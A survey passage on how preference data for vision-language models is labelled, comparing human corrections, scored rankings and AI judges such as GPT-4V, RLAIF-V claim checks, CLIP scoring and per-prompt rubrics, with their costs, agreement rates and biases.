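Marking an error also doesn't tell the model the right answer. If an annotator marks "four dogs" as inaccurate, the model learns to avoid "four" but gets no evidence about whether there are three dogs or five. Yu and colleagues raised this objection when they introduced RLHF-V.

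### Rewriting the wrong passages

RLHF-V's annotators replaced each hallucinated passage in a model's answers with a correct one. Yu and colleagues took some of their 1,400 prompts from an existing instruction dataset and had GPT-4 write the rest, which ask for image descriptions. Muffin, the model they planned to train, answered the prompts. The corrected answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or about 3,700 corrections in total. Of these, 41.2% concern objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes such as colour, and the rest actions and other details.

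An annotator who corrects an answer does not have to weigh its faults against those of another.

Yu and colleagues report that RLHF-V cut hallucination by 34.8%. That figure is a relative reduction in one kind of error, mentions of objects, which fell from 33.6% of answers to 21.9%. The share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%. Part of that drop came from elsewhere, because Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, an older dataset of short questions and human answers about images. The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error in their 146-question human evaluation:

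| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before this training | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| VQAv2 and the corrections | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone accounts for half of the overall drop and most of the drop in wrong numbers. It did not reduce errors about objects or positions, so those improvements came from the corrections. The corrections reduced the number of answers with any hallucination from about 95 to 81, which is useful but modest for the dataset's main purpose.

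To compare corrections with plain choices, Yu and colleagues trained one model on 2,200 choices from LLaVA-RLHF and another on 200 of their own corrections. The two had similar hallucination rates. They attribute this to corrections being clearer labels and showing exactly where each error is. But Muffin, the model they were training, wrote the rejected answers in their data, while a different model wrote both answers in each LLaVA-RLHF pair. Training on a model's own mistakes often works better, so the form of the label may explain only part of the advantage.

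Correcting an answer also takes longer than choosing between answers. At 30 cents each, 2,200 comparisons cost $660, so 200 corrections would be cheaper only if each cost less than $3.30. That seems achievable for answers of about 64 words, but less so for long answers with many errors.

A correction is reliable only for the image the annotator saw. Training programs often crop images at random for variety, which can cut out an object the text mentions or change its position in the frame. When Yu and colleagues allowed cropping, the share of answers with position errors rose from 7.5% to 13.7%, and the share with any hallucination rose to 59.6%.

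Corrections also keep roughly to the level of detail in the model's own answer. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of more detailed training text by fine-tuning their model on 1,200 descriptions from GPT-4V, which was much better at recognizing detail. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with hallucinations rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They think it had learned to describe details that it could not recognize. An annotator who writes a new answer could cause the same problem by including small print that the model can't read.

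### Scoring, ranking and explaining

For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues had more than 50 annotators work for two months, while eight experts in multimodal research checked their labels. For most prompts, the annotator saw the image or video, the question and four models' answers on one screen.

The annotator scored each answer on three dimensions:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the answer gets objects, their attributes and their relationships right.
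- **Helpfulness:** whether it follows the instructions and helps the user understand the image or task.
- **Ethics:** whether it avoids harm, unfairness and breaches of privacy.

Each scale had five levels, and annotators gave a brief reason for each score. They then ranked all the answers overall and explained the ranking. When answers tied, the annotators wrote a correct one or made a good one worse by hand.

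Separate scores preserve information that a ranking loses. For example, a developer who wants only to reduce hallucination could build pairs from the faithfulness scores. But the scales overlap, because an answer earns the top level for faithfulness only if it also includes "useful additional details". A short answer with no mistakes may therefore score lower than a longer one, and length could become a shortcut to a high score even on the scale meant to measure accuracy.

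The guidelines also give no rule for combining the three scores, so annotators may disagree about whether an accurate but unhelpful answer should rank above a helpful one with a small error. LLaVA-RLHF's rule would settle that case, but it would let a trivial error outweigh a large difference in helpfulness.

The 9,575 long image questions took annotators more than eight minutes each on average, or more than 1,270 hours in total, not counting short questions, videos or safety prompts. Ranking four answers can yield six pairs, so the time per pair is about 80 seconds. Ranking also lets annotators read each answer once, instead of the three times needed if all six pairs were shown separately.

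### What the written reasons added to a reward model

An ordinary reward model learns only which answer annotators preferred, so their explanations go unused. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to write a critique of each answer before scoring it. The annotators' notes were accurate but terse, so the team first had GPT-4o expand them and told it not to add claims.

The test had 170 pairs taken from MM-RLHF itself. The stricter measure in the table counts a question as correct only if the reward model orders every pair of its answers correctly:

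| Training and test conditions | Pairs ordered correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 75% | 50% |
| Annotators' own reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Reasons expanded by GPT-4o | 85% | 67% |
| Annotators' reasons supplied during the test | 93% | 87% |

The first gain is doubtful. The scores that Zhang and colleagues give for each type of question are consistent with a test of 46 questions. By those scores, the model without reasons got 26 questions fully right, as many as the model with the annotators' own reasons. Its overall score would then be 57%, but the paper gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues also write that training directly on the short reasons brought no significant improvement.

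The expanded reasons look more useful, but the gain from 57% to 67% is only five questions. The model improved most on long questions, getting four of the ten fully right without reasons, eight with the annotators' reasons and all ten with the expanded ones. That makes sense, because a reason can point to the one detail that decided a comparison between two long texts.

The last row is an upper limit rather than a practical result, because nobody would need a reward model for answers that a person had already critiqued. It suggests that the model can score answers correctly when given a good critique, and that writing the critique is the harder part. Even with the annotators' reasons, the model got only one in six safety questions fully right.

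The test questions came from the same dataset and annotators as the training data, which favours this reward model. On an outside reward benchmark, the model averaged 50.2%, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o.

### Why people disagree about long answers

Annotators with exactly the same standards can still disagree because they miss errors. Suppose one description has one error and another has two, and an annotator has a 70% chance of noticing each error. The annotator will see fewer errors in the better description 62% of the time, the same number in both 32% of the time, and fewer in the worse one 6% of the time. If ties split evenly, the annotator picks the better description 78% of the time, and two such annotators agree on only 65% of pairs.

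People also weigh errors differently. Yu and colleagues point out that long answers tend to have different strengths and faults, so neither is obviously better. This happens in one of the worked examples for LLaVA-RLHF's annotators, where both answers describe a crowded street. According to the explanation, one answer wrongly mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the other invents an umbrella. The official label favours the answer with the umbrella, perhaps because it has fewer errors. But according to the same explanation, the picture does show an Apple shop, so annotators could reasonably count the errors differently.

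People disagree more when the answers are closer in quality. *LPOI* (2025) proposes a preference training method and reports a small human evaluation of it. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 80 answer pairs, half from each of two hallucination benchmarks. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When workers compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO, alpha was 0.74 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other. When the comparison was with the strongest rival method, alpha was 0.67 and 0.63.

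High agreement can mean that the pairs are easy to judge. *VideoJudge* (2025), a project to train AI judges for video, had models write answers of deliberately different quality. Two annotators agreed on 94.8% of 250 pairs. These were the hardest pairs in the dataset, with answers one step apart on the quality scale, but the annotators also had a detailed written description of each video, so they could check the answers against the text instead of searching the video for evidence.

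Corrected for chance, that agreement is 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two annotators. Lu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.59 for conversations from their public website, where nobody controlled how much the answers differed. LLaVA-RLHF's 69% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.38 if annotators had two options and used them equally often.

Better tools can make hard comparisons easier. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests AI judges on videos that would have taken annotators too long to watch in full. To help annotators compare answers, a model picked out the moments relevant to the question and to each sentence of the answers, and the screen underlined the words that differed. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.78, and they chose the answer that the researchers had intended to be better in 93% of ratings. However, annotators may miss evidence in parts of the video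 that the model did not pick.

### How developers check the labels

Most checks on annotators start before they label the dataset. LLaVA-RLHF's annotators took a five-question test, and M-HalDetect's had to score at least 85% on the examples in a training course. Five questions are too few to measure accuracy well. Someone who is right 80% of the time would answer all five correctly only about a third of the time, and someone guessing between two options would still get a perfect score about 3% of the time.

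Developers can mix questions with obvious answers into the labelling work. These made up 10% of the samples in *PlaylistEval*, and the researchers threw out all the ratings of anyone who failed one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other problems. Such questions catch people who click without reading, but not careful annotators who miss a small error, which is probably the more common problem with long descriptions.

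Expert review can catch labeling errors. Zhang and colleagues had their experts inspect the annotations regularly and sent poor samples back to be relabeled. The annotation screen included a section where a reviewer confirmed the scores.

Several annotators can also judge the same pair. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The same money would buy single labels for three times as many pairs, so repeated labels make the most sense for a test set, where a wrong label counts a model's correct choice as a mistake.

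Some developers drop the pairs on which annotators disagree. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) removed 15% of its samples because of conflicting preferences. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes comparisons where the choice was genuinely hard.

The instructions given to annotators need checking too. LLaVA-RLHF's guidance includes an example about a cat on a couch that labels the first answer as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation beneath it describes a mistake in the first answer and none in the second. A diagram in the same paper marks the second answer as better, so the label is probably an error. If the annotators saw the example as printed, some may have learned to label answers the wrong way round.

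### Who the annotators are

The people who label answers range from anonymous online workers to specialists. LLaVA-RLHF used 28 Mechanical Turk workers, and M-HalDetect used 10 annotators through the data-labelling company Scale AI. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled all the pairs in *Omni-Reward*. The experts who supervised MM-RLHF had academic backgrounds and strong English. The workers for *LPOI* came from English-speaking countries.

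When a small group labels a dataset, a few people can have a large influence on it. Half of LLaVA-RLHF's workers labelled 278 items or fewer, while one labelled 4,006. The average was about 540, which implies about 15,000 labels in total. The dataset has only 10,000, perhaps because the total includes trials and repeats. The one worker made about a quarter of the 15,000. If that worker tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model would have learned to score them higher.

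Computer science students may notice technical mistakes that other people miss, but they may also accept a dense explanation that most users would find unhelpful. Either group may not resemble the people who will use the finished model.

Figures on pay are sparse and hard to compare. *PlaylistEval*'s annotators earned an average of $8.23 an hour for 87 hours of work, which is above the US federal minimum wage. *LPOI* paid at most 50 cents per task. LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons cost 30 cents each, including any fee to the website. Even if workers received the full 30 cents, they would have to finish a comparison about every two minutes to match *PlaylistEval*'s hourly rate. That is little time to check two paragraphs against a photograph, so payment per item gives workers a reason to hurry.

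Safety data puts another burden on annotators. The prompts Zhang and colleagues built for MM-RLHF include 200 about violence and 100 about self-injury, and annotators had to look at the image and read each model's answer closely enough to score it. Taken literally, the rule for ties would also require them to write a harmful answer whenever all the models had refused equally well. The prompt counts give some idea of what annotators were exposed to, but they don't show whether annotators could decline such tasks or had any support.

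### Preferences that differ between people and over time

Repeated judgements suggest that some disagreement comes from inconsistency within each person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, but a single vote is still weak evidence even of what the voter prefers. Two different annotators agreed about as often for LLaVA-RLHF, though the tasks were very different. The ten participants compared only text and chose the answer they would like to receive, while LLaVA-RLHF's annotators were asked about errors.

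Other disagreements are real differences in taste, and ordinary preference training handles these badly. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score for everyone. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the short answer's score is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of the short answer after training are

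$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favor of the short answer are 58 to 1, so the model would write it 98% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would do so 69% of the time. So when $\beta$ is low, a small majority in the labels can almost eliminate the answer that a large minority prefers.

One remedy is to include the judging criterion in the prompt. In *Omni-Reward*, annotators first wrote criteria in their own words, and three annotators then judged each pair by a stated criterion. The same pair can have different winners under different criteria without contradiction. The reward model becomes $r(c, x, y)$, where $c$ is the criterion, and no longer has to average over people who want different things.

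Writing good criteria was difficult. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their samples because the criteria were invalid, then removed those with conflicting preferences, which left 3,725 pairs for a benchmark. For training, they had GPT-4o write criteria to fit pairs from existing datasets, so those criteria are a model's predictions of what people might want.

*A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma, 2026) studies preferences that a user states on the spot. One person may want books arranged by colour, for example, and another alphabetically. A model wrote 128 questions, each with an image, a stated preference and four possible actions. Five people recruited through the website Prolific then chose the action that best fitted each preference.

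This measures whether people agree on how to satisfy someone else's preference, which should be easier than agreeing on what they themselves like. Even so, no action received a majority on 16 of the 128 questions. Gao and colleagues dropped those questions, so the benchmark does not test how a model handles an ambiguous stated preference.

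## How AI models label the answers

An AI judge can check answers against the image in place of a human annotator. The simplest method is to show a strong model the image, prompt and candidate answers together and ask for scores, which is how Li and colleagues labelled the answers to VLFeedback's 82,385 prompts. Other dataset makers break the task into small questions, train a model specifically for judging, or have the policy judge its own answers. These methods all save human work, but AI judges have faults that careful annotators don't, such as barely using the image.

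### Scoring whole answers

For each prompt, GPT-4V received the image, the question and four answers in a single request, along with written guidelines. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, and gave a short reason for each score. Li and colleagues averaged each answer's three scores. For every pair of answers, they marked the one with the higher average as chosen, and they dropped tied pairs.

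Suppose the request is to describe a photograph of a red bus outside a bakery. These answers and scores are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one short, correct sentence | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.33 |
| B: a full description that gets the colour of the awning wrong | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
| C: a short description with a cyclist who isn't there | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.33 |
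| D: a description of a tram at a station | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 |

Four answers make six pairs, but A and B tie, so that pair is dropped. LLaVA-RLHF's rule, which puts hallucinations first, would have kept the pair and preferred A. The average weights helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics equally, so an answer with 5 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 2 for ethics would average 4.00 and beat C, even though a 2 for ethics means GPT-4V considers the answer unsafe or potentially harmful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a plain average may not be the best way to combine the scores.

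The helpfulness and faithfulness scores also had similar distributions across the dataset, and Li and colleagues suspect that answers which seemed helpful got extra credit for faithfulness. In one published example, the prompt was to name the main objects in a picture. The chosen answer rambles about two cows in a barn for roughly 200 words. It makes several doubtful statements, wrongly calls the photograph black and white, and breaks off mid-sentence. GPT-4V gave it 4 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness. The rejected answer is a single sentence about a cow and a calf in a barn. It got 1 for both because, according to GPT-4V, there is no calf.

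### What the scores add

A judge that simply preferred long answers, or its own, would also produce labels that look reasonable. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained two more models on the same answers but ignored the scores. For one model, the longest answer was always the chosen one, and a random shorter answer was the rejected one. For the other, GPT-4V's answer always won. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, the first version of the VLFeedback paper, give these results for Qwen-VL-Chat:

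| Chosen answer | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1440.5 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 |
| Always the longest | 1393.8 | 355.4 | 2.59 | 44.5 |
| Always GPT-4V's | 1460.9 | 353.6 | 2.81 | 45.9 |
| The one GPT-4V scored higher | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 |

Training on the scores gave the best result on all four tests, so they carry information that neither length nor authorship provides.

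The 2024 version of the paper reaches the same conclusion, but in that version, always choosing GPT-4V's answer lowered the perception score to 1210 instead of raising it slightly. The newer dataset has only about 2,100 more prompts, which seems too few to explain a gap of 250 points. The test format may explain more, because MME asks for a yes or a no and the model trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers tended to write detailed responses instead. A small change in training could therefore change its score a lot, so the fall to 1210 is weak evidence that the model's visual perception had become worse.

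Both rules were easy to overfit. With either rule, the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers kept growing during training, whereas training on the scored pairs stabilized. However, the model needed many scored pairs to improve. After training on a fifth of VLFeedback, about 80,000 pairs, it scored 45.1 on MM-Vet, no better than before.

Neither control tests whether GPT-4V's labels depend on the image. A judge could beat the longest-answer rule from the text alone, by noticing that an answer is vague or contradicts itself. Testing this would require a third control in which GPT-4V scored the answers without the image.

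### Splitting an answer into claims

Weaker models are poor at scoring whole answers. When Yu and colleagues asked an open model to give each answer an overall score, people agreed with 66.7% of the resulting labels. For RLAIF-V, they had the model judge one claim at a time, and agreement rose to 96.7%.

A language model first splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The open model then looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no". An answer with claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$ loses a point for every claim where "no" is more likely:

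$$S(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\,\big]$$

If the model rejects two of an answer's eight claims, the answer scores −2, and it beats any answer to the same prompt that scores −3 or lower.

Much of the advantage comes from adding up many easy decisions. Suppose a labelling model catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. Two answers make eight claims each, with one false claim in the first answer and three in the second. If the model's mistakes are independent, the first answer gets the better score 83% of the time, the second does 4% of the time, and they tie 13% of the time. Ties produce no pair, so about 96% of the remaining labels are right.

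Labelling claim by claim also worked better for training. Training on pairs labelled with overall scores lowered the share of LLaVA 1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object only from 54.5% to 53.1%, while training on pairs labelled claim by claim lowered it to 20.6%. The labelling model's ability still matters when answers are split into claims. With the smaller OmniLMM-12B as the labelling model, agreement with people was 90.0% and the share of descriptions with an invented object was 33.0%.

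The agreement figures count a label as right if people thought the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count as agreement. All three percentages are multiples of 1/30, so the check may have covered as few as 30 pairs, which would make the figures imprecise.

Counting false claims doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. "This is a room" contains no false claims, so it would rank above a detailed description with one mistake. Yu and colleagues reduce this bias toward short answers by balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, but a long answer can still omit what the user asked about. The count also gives every claim the same weight. If an answer describes a black cat on the sofa when the image has no cat, that one mistake may count as three false claims, while misreading the dose on a medicine bottle counts as one.

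Even so, the trained model remained helpful. On a benchmark where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4V's, LLaVA 1.5-7B's overall win rate rose from 16.2% to 22.5%, and its win rate for trustworthiness alone rose from 36.9% to 47.2%.

### Trained critics and reward models

Developers can also train a model to judge answers. LLaVA-Critic (2024) is a LLaVA-OneVision model fine-tuned on example evaluations, mainly from GPT-4o. It takes an image, a question and one or two answers, and outputs a score or a preference with an explanation. Skywork-VL Reward (2025) is an ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL, so it outputs only a score for each answer.

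A written critique lets a person see why the judge model preferred another answer. When there are many candidates, scoring each one takes less work than comparing every pair, because ten answers need ten scores but 45 comparisons. With either method, the judge tends to repeat the faults in the labels it was trained on, so one trained on GPT-4o's judgements will probably share some of GPT-4o's preferences.

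General-purpose models have since caught up with these specialized models. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on five sets of human preferences. Skywork-VL Reward picked the preferred answer 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-30B, a newer open model prompted to judge without further training.

Another specialist, IXC-2.5-Reward, scored between 67% and 69% on three of the sets but 86% and 90% on the other two, which consist of users' votes from VisionArena and WildVision. Yu, Hong and colleagues mark those two scores as probably contaminated, meaning the model had likely seen the data in training. Anyone choosing a judge by its benchmark score has to check for contamination, especially since reward models are often trained on the same few public collections.

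### Labels from the policy itself and from CLIP

SIMA (2024) uses the same model, LLaVA 1.5-7B, to write the answers and to label them. The model writes two answers to a prompt, one by always taking the most likely next word and one by sampling. It is then given the image and both answers, and picks the better one, with instructions to check objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The judging prompt also includes the reference answer from the source dataset, so the label doesn't depend only on the model's reading of the image.

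RLAIF-V's self-labelling run, in which OmniLMM-12B checked its own claims, had no such reference and still cut hallucination sharply. A model can correct itself when its errors are occasional. If it wrongly writes "wok" in one sample out of ten but answers "no" when asked whether there is a wok, the claim check catches the error. The check misses errors that the model makes consistently, because it will also answer "yes" when asked about the wok.

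After DPO, the policy can also score answers without a judging prompt, because the change in an answer's probability serves as a reward. Yu and colleagues divide that reward by the number of tokens $T$:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Without the division, the reward favoured short answers. When Yu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5-7B, the picks were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples, compared with 3.9 words longer with the division. Letting the trained OmniLMM-12B choose among 16 of its own answers lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 35.6% to 29.5% in a human evaluation. Yu and colleagues used these scores to choose answers for users, but they could also be used to label new pairs.

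CLIP-DPO (2024) needs no language model as a judge. It generates several answers to prompts from the policy's earlier training data and ranks them by CLIP similarity. CLIP turns the image into a vector $u$ and the text into a vector $v$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Simple rules then filter the pairs before DPO. Its developers report less hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 and in the small MobileVLM V2 models.

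Scoring with CLIP takes very little compute, since CLIP is much smaller than a model like GPT-4V and encodes each image once. It works best for detecting whether an object is present. CLIP is much less sensitive to counts and to who is doing what, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" get similar scores for the same photograph. It also accepts at most 77 tokens of text, which excludes much of a long description.

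### A written rubric for each prompt

General guidelines such as VLFeedback's require a judge to reward accuracy but don't specify which facts matter for a particular question. Yu, Hong and colleagues, at Huawei, generate a separate checklist for every prompt. They first have four models answer a large pool of prompts and keep the prompts on which the models disagree. Several strong reasoning models then draft checklists, and a further model call merges the drafts. The drafting models also receive the source dataset's human answers, but only if those are reliable.

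Each item on the checklist has a criterion, a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. Essential items cover what the question asks for, and additional items cover supporting facts or steps. The policy generates 32 answers to the prompt. A judge scores each answer three times on every item, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 each time, and the median becomes the item's score. The answer's total is the sum of its item scores, each multiplied by the item's weight.

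Suppose the question is which quarter had the highest sales in a chart, and by how much it beat the quarter before. This checklist and its scores are invented:

| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the third quarter | Essential | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the difference as 12,000 | Essential | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the second quarter's value correctly | Additional | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
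| Notes that the axis is in thousands | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 8 | 5 | 2 |

A chosen answer must get full credit on the essential items, with at most one partial credit. A rejected answer must fail an essential item or get partial credit on at least two. The totals must also differ by a minimum margin, which was 5 in the experiments comparing these rules. Only A and C form a pair here. Yu, Hong and colleagues keep the four pairs with the widest margins for each prompt and use no answer more than twice. Because the total is a plain sum, pairs from prompts with long checklists reach the margin more easily, so these prompts will probably supply more of the pairs.

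With rubrics, Qwen3-VL-30B's average accuracy on the five preference sets rose from 71.7% to 74.8%, about the same as GPT-5.4 without them (74.9%). The gain was largest on VL-RewardBench, from 65.5% to 73.5%, and accuracy fell slightly on one of the other sets. The comparison with GPT-5.4 favors the smaller model, though, because stronger models wrote the rubrics and had already interpreted the images.

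On three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning, Qwen3-VL-30B averaged 81.1% before preference training. Training on its samples raised the average to 82.7% when they were labelled by rubric, but lowered it to 75.8% when they were labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Wang and colleagues got large gains from final-answer labels in MMPR, but they used an extra loss term for imitating the chosen answers, which was absent from the Huawei runs. The result shows that rubrics are safer under plain DPO, but the gap might have been smaller with the extra term.

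On a broader in-house benchmark, training with rubrics raised the score from 59.5 to 61.0. The paper's larger figure of 8.65 points compares the trained model with one instructed to be brief, which scored 52.4. Of the pairing rules, the one about essential items mattered most. Without the split between essential and additional items, the score was 58.4, below the untrained model's 59.5. Choosing the pairs with the widest margins made little difference, since random pairs above the minimum margin gave 60.8.

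### Favouring the first answer or the longer one

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests AI judges on text answers in several languages and shows them each pair in both orders. On overall quality, the judges' verdicts were consistent in 70.3% of comparisons. They picked whichever answer came first both times in 16.4%, and whichever came second both times in 5.4%. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) reversed the order of answers for five judges that look at images and found that order affected some much more than others.

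The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice with the order swapped and keep a pair only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of requests but removes every label that the order alone decided. It doesn't remove errors that the judge makes in both orders, and the pairs it discards are mostly close comparisons. More requests are needed if a judge sees four answers at once, as GPT-4V did for VLFeedback. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but four requests are enough to put each answer in each position once. Scoring answers separately, as RLAIF-V does, avoids the effect of order.

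Swapping the answers can also give a misleading measure of position bias. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a multilingual test of image judges, defines position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. This works if the better answer is in the same position in every pair before the swap. If it is first in only half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer will score 50% in both orders and appear to have no bias.

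In some tests, greater length sways AI judges more than a favourable position does. Lee and colleagues found this by giving judges two versions of an answer with the same meaning, one wordier than the other. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. People also prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken answers, measured a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for human ones. Removing all preference for length would therefore move the labels further from people's choices, although it might make them more accurate.

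Reasoning before the verdict helps some judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that it made text judges less affected by the position and length of the answers. With images, the evidence is mixed. In the rubric experiments, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's average accuracy from 71.7% to 69.2% but raised the 32-billion-parameter version's from 73.9% to 74.5%.

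Matching the lengths of the two answers is a more direct remedy, but it leaves a related bias toward the more informative answer. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. Among the AI judges they tested, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time, well below chance, when they preferred the less informative one. This 59-point gap shrank to 45 points when the answers had similar lengths.

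Some of that gap may come from noise in the human labels. If annotators were split on a pair, a judge that leans towards the fuller answer will match or miss the label by chance, and both outcomes widen the gap. But the judge also made clear errors. In one case, it was given a question about the name of a park that the picture doesn't show. The right answer says so, and the wrong answer gives a name supposedly carved on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name wasn't visible.

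### Judging without using the image

Zou and colleagues also ran the judges without the image. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge was 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, it was 61.1% with the image and 57.9% without it. No judge gained more than about four points from the image on either benchmark, and two did slightly better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Some pairs are easy to judge from the text, so a small gain doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. But together with the park example, it suggests that the judges use much less of the image than they can see.

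Lee and colleagues tested single scores instead of comparisons. They wrote questions that need the image, had judges score answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture and asked again. If the score goes from $y$ to $\hat{y}$, they record the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

A score that falls from 8 to 1 gives 100%. These are the average drops for some of the 26 models:

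| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 96% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 16% |

An average drop of 5% turns an 8 into about 7.7, so GPT-4.1 mini scored answers about a black rectangle almost as highly as answers about a photograph. General ability doesn't explain the ranking, since GPT-5.1 is much stronger than LLaVA-Critic-7B at most tasks. Training as a critic didn't solve the problem either, and the larger LLaVA-Critic did worse than the smaller one. The test is a somewhat indirect measure for preference data, because a judge that gives every answer a low score when the image is missing may still compare two answers badly when the image is there.

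Telling the judge to inspect the question, image and answer in turn helped a little. It raised the overall reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but barely changed it for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

A reference answer gives the judge something to check against, but a poor one can make its judgments less accurate. Zou and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. Its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. It got better at rejecting informative but wrong answers, but it also rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

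Their better method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidates. The judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them into one text that contains every true detail from either, and then compares each original with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%, and to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. When the more informative answer was the wrong one, GPT-4o was right 45.3% of the time instead of 26.3%, a big improvement but still below chance. The method takes about twice as long per pair. It also depends on how accurately the judge reads the image, and the much weaker LLaVA 1.5-13B gained only three points.

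### Favouring its own style and sharing its mistakes

GPT-4V scored its own answers in VLFeedback well above other models' answers. Its answers may have been better, but an average score can't separate quality from favouritism. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. They had 12 models caption 4,500 photographs, and each model then scored all the captions. After adjusting for how strict each judge was, they compared each model's rating of its own captions with the ratings all 12 judges gave those captions.

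Every model rated its own captions above the judges' average. GPT-4o's rating of itself was 1.08 standard deviations above that average, and InternVL2.5-8B's was 3.03 above, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. These numbers measure how much a model stands out from the other judges, not how many points it adds to its score, so a small difference looks large when the others nearly agree. Related models also tended to favour each other. LLaVA 1.5 gave high ratings to two later LLaVA models, which reuse parts of its training data or pipeline.

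Giving the judges human-written captions as references had mixed effects. GPT-4o's preference for its own captions fell from 1.08 to 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64, and InternVL's didn't change. Combining the scores of five models worked better. The combined judge rated InternVL's captions only 0.34 above average and matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did, but five models have to score each answer. An option that takes less compute for a preference dataset is to sample both answers from the same model, as RLAIF-V does, so that the judge's stylistic bias applies equally to both.

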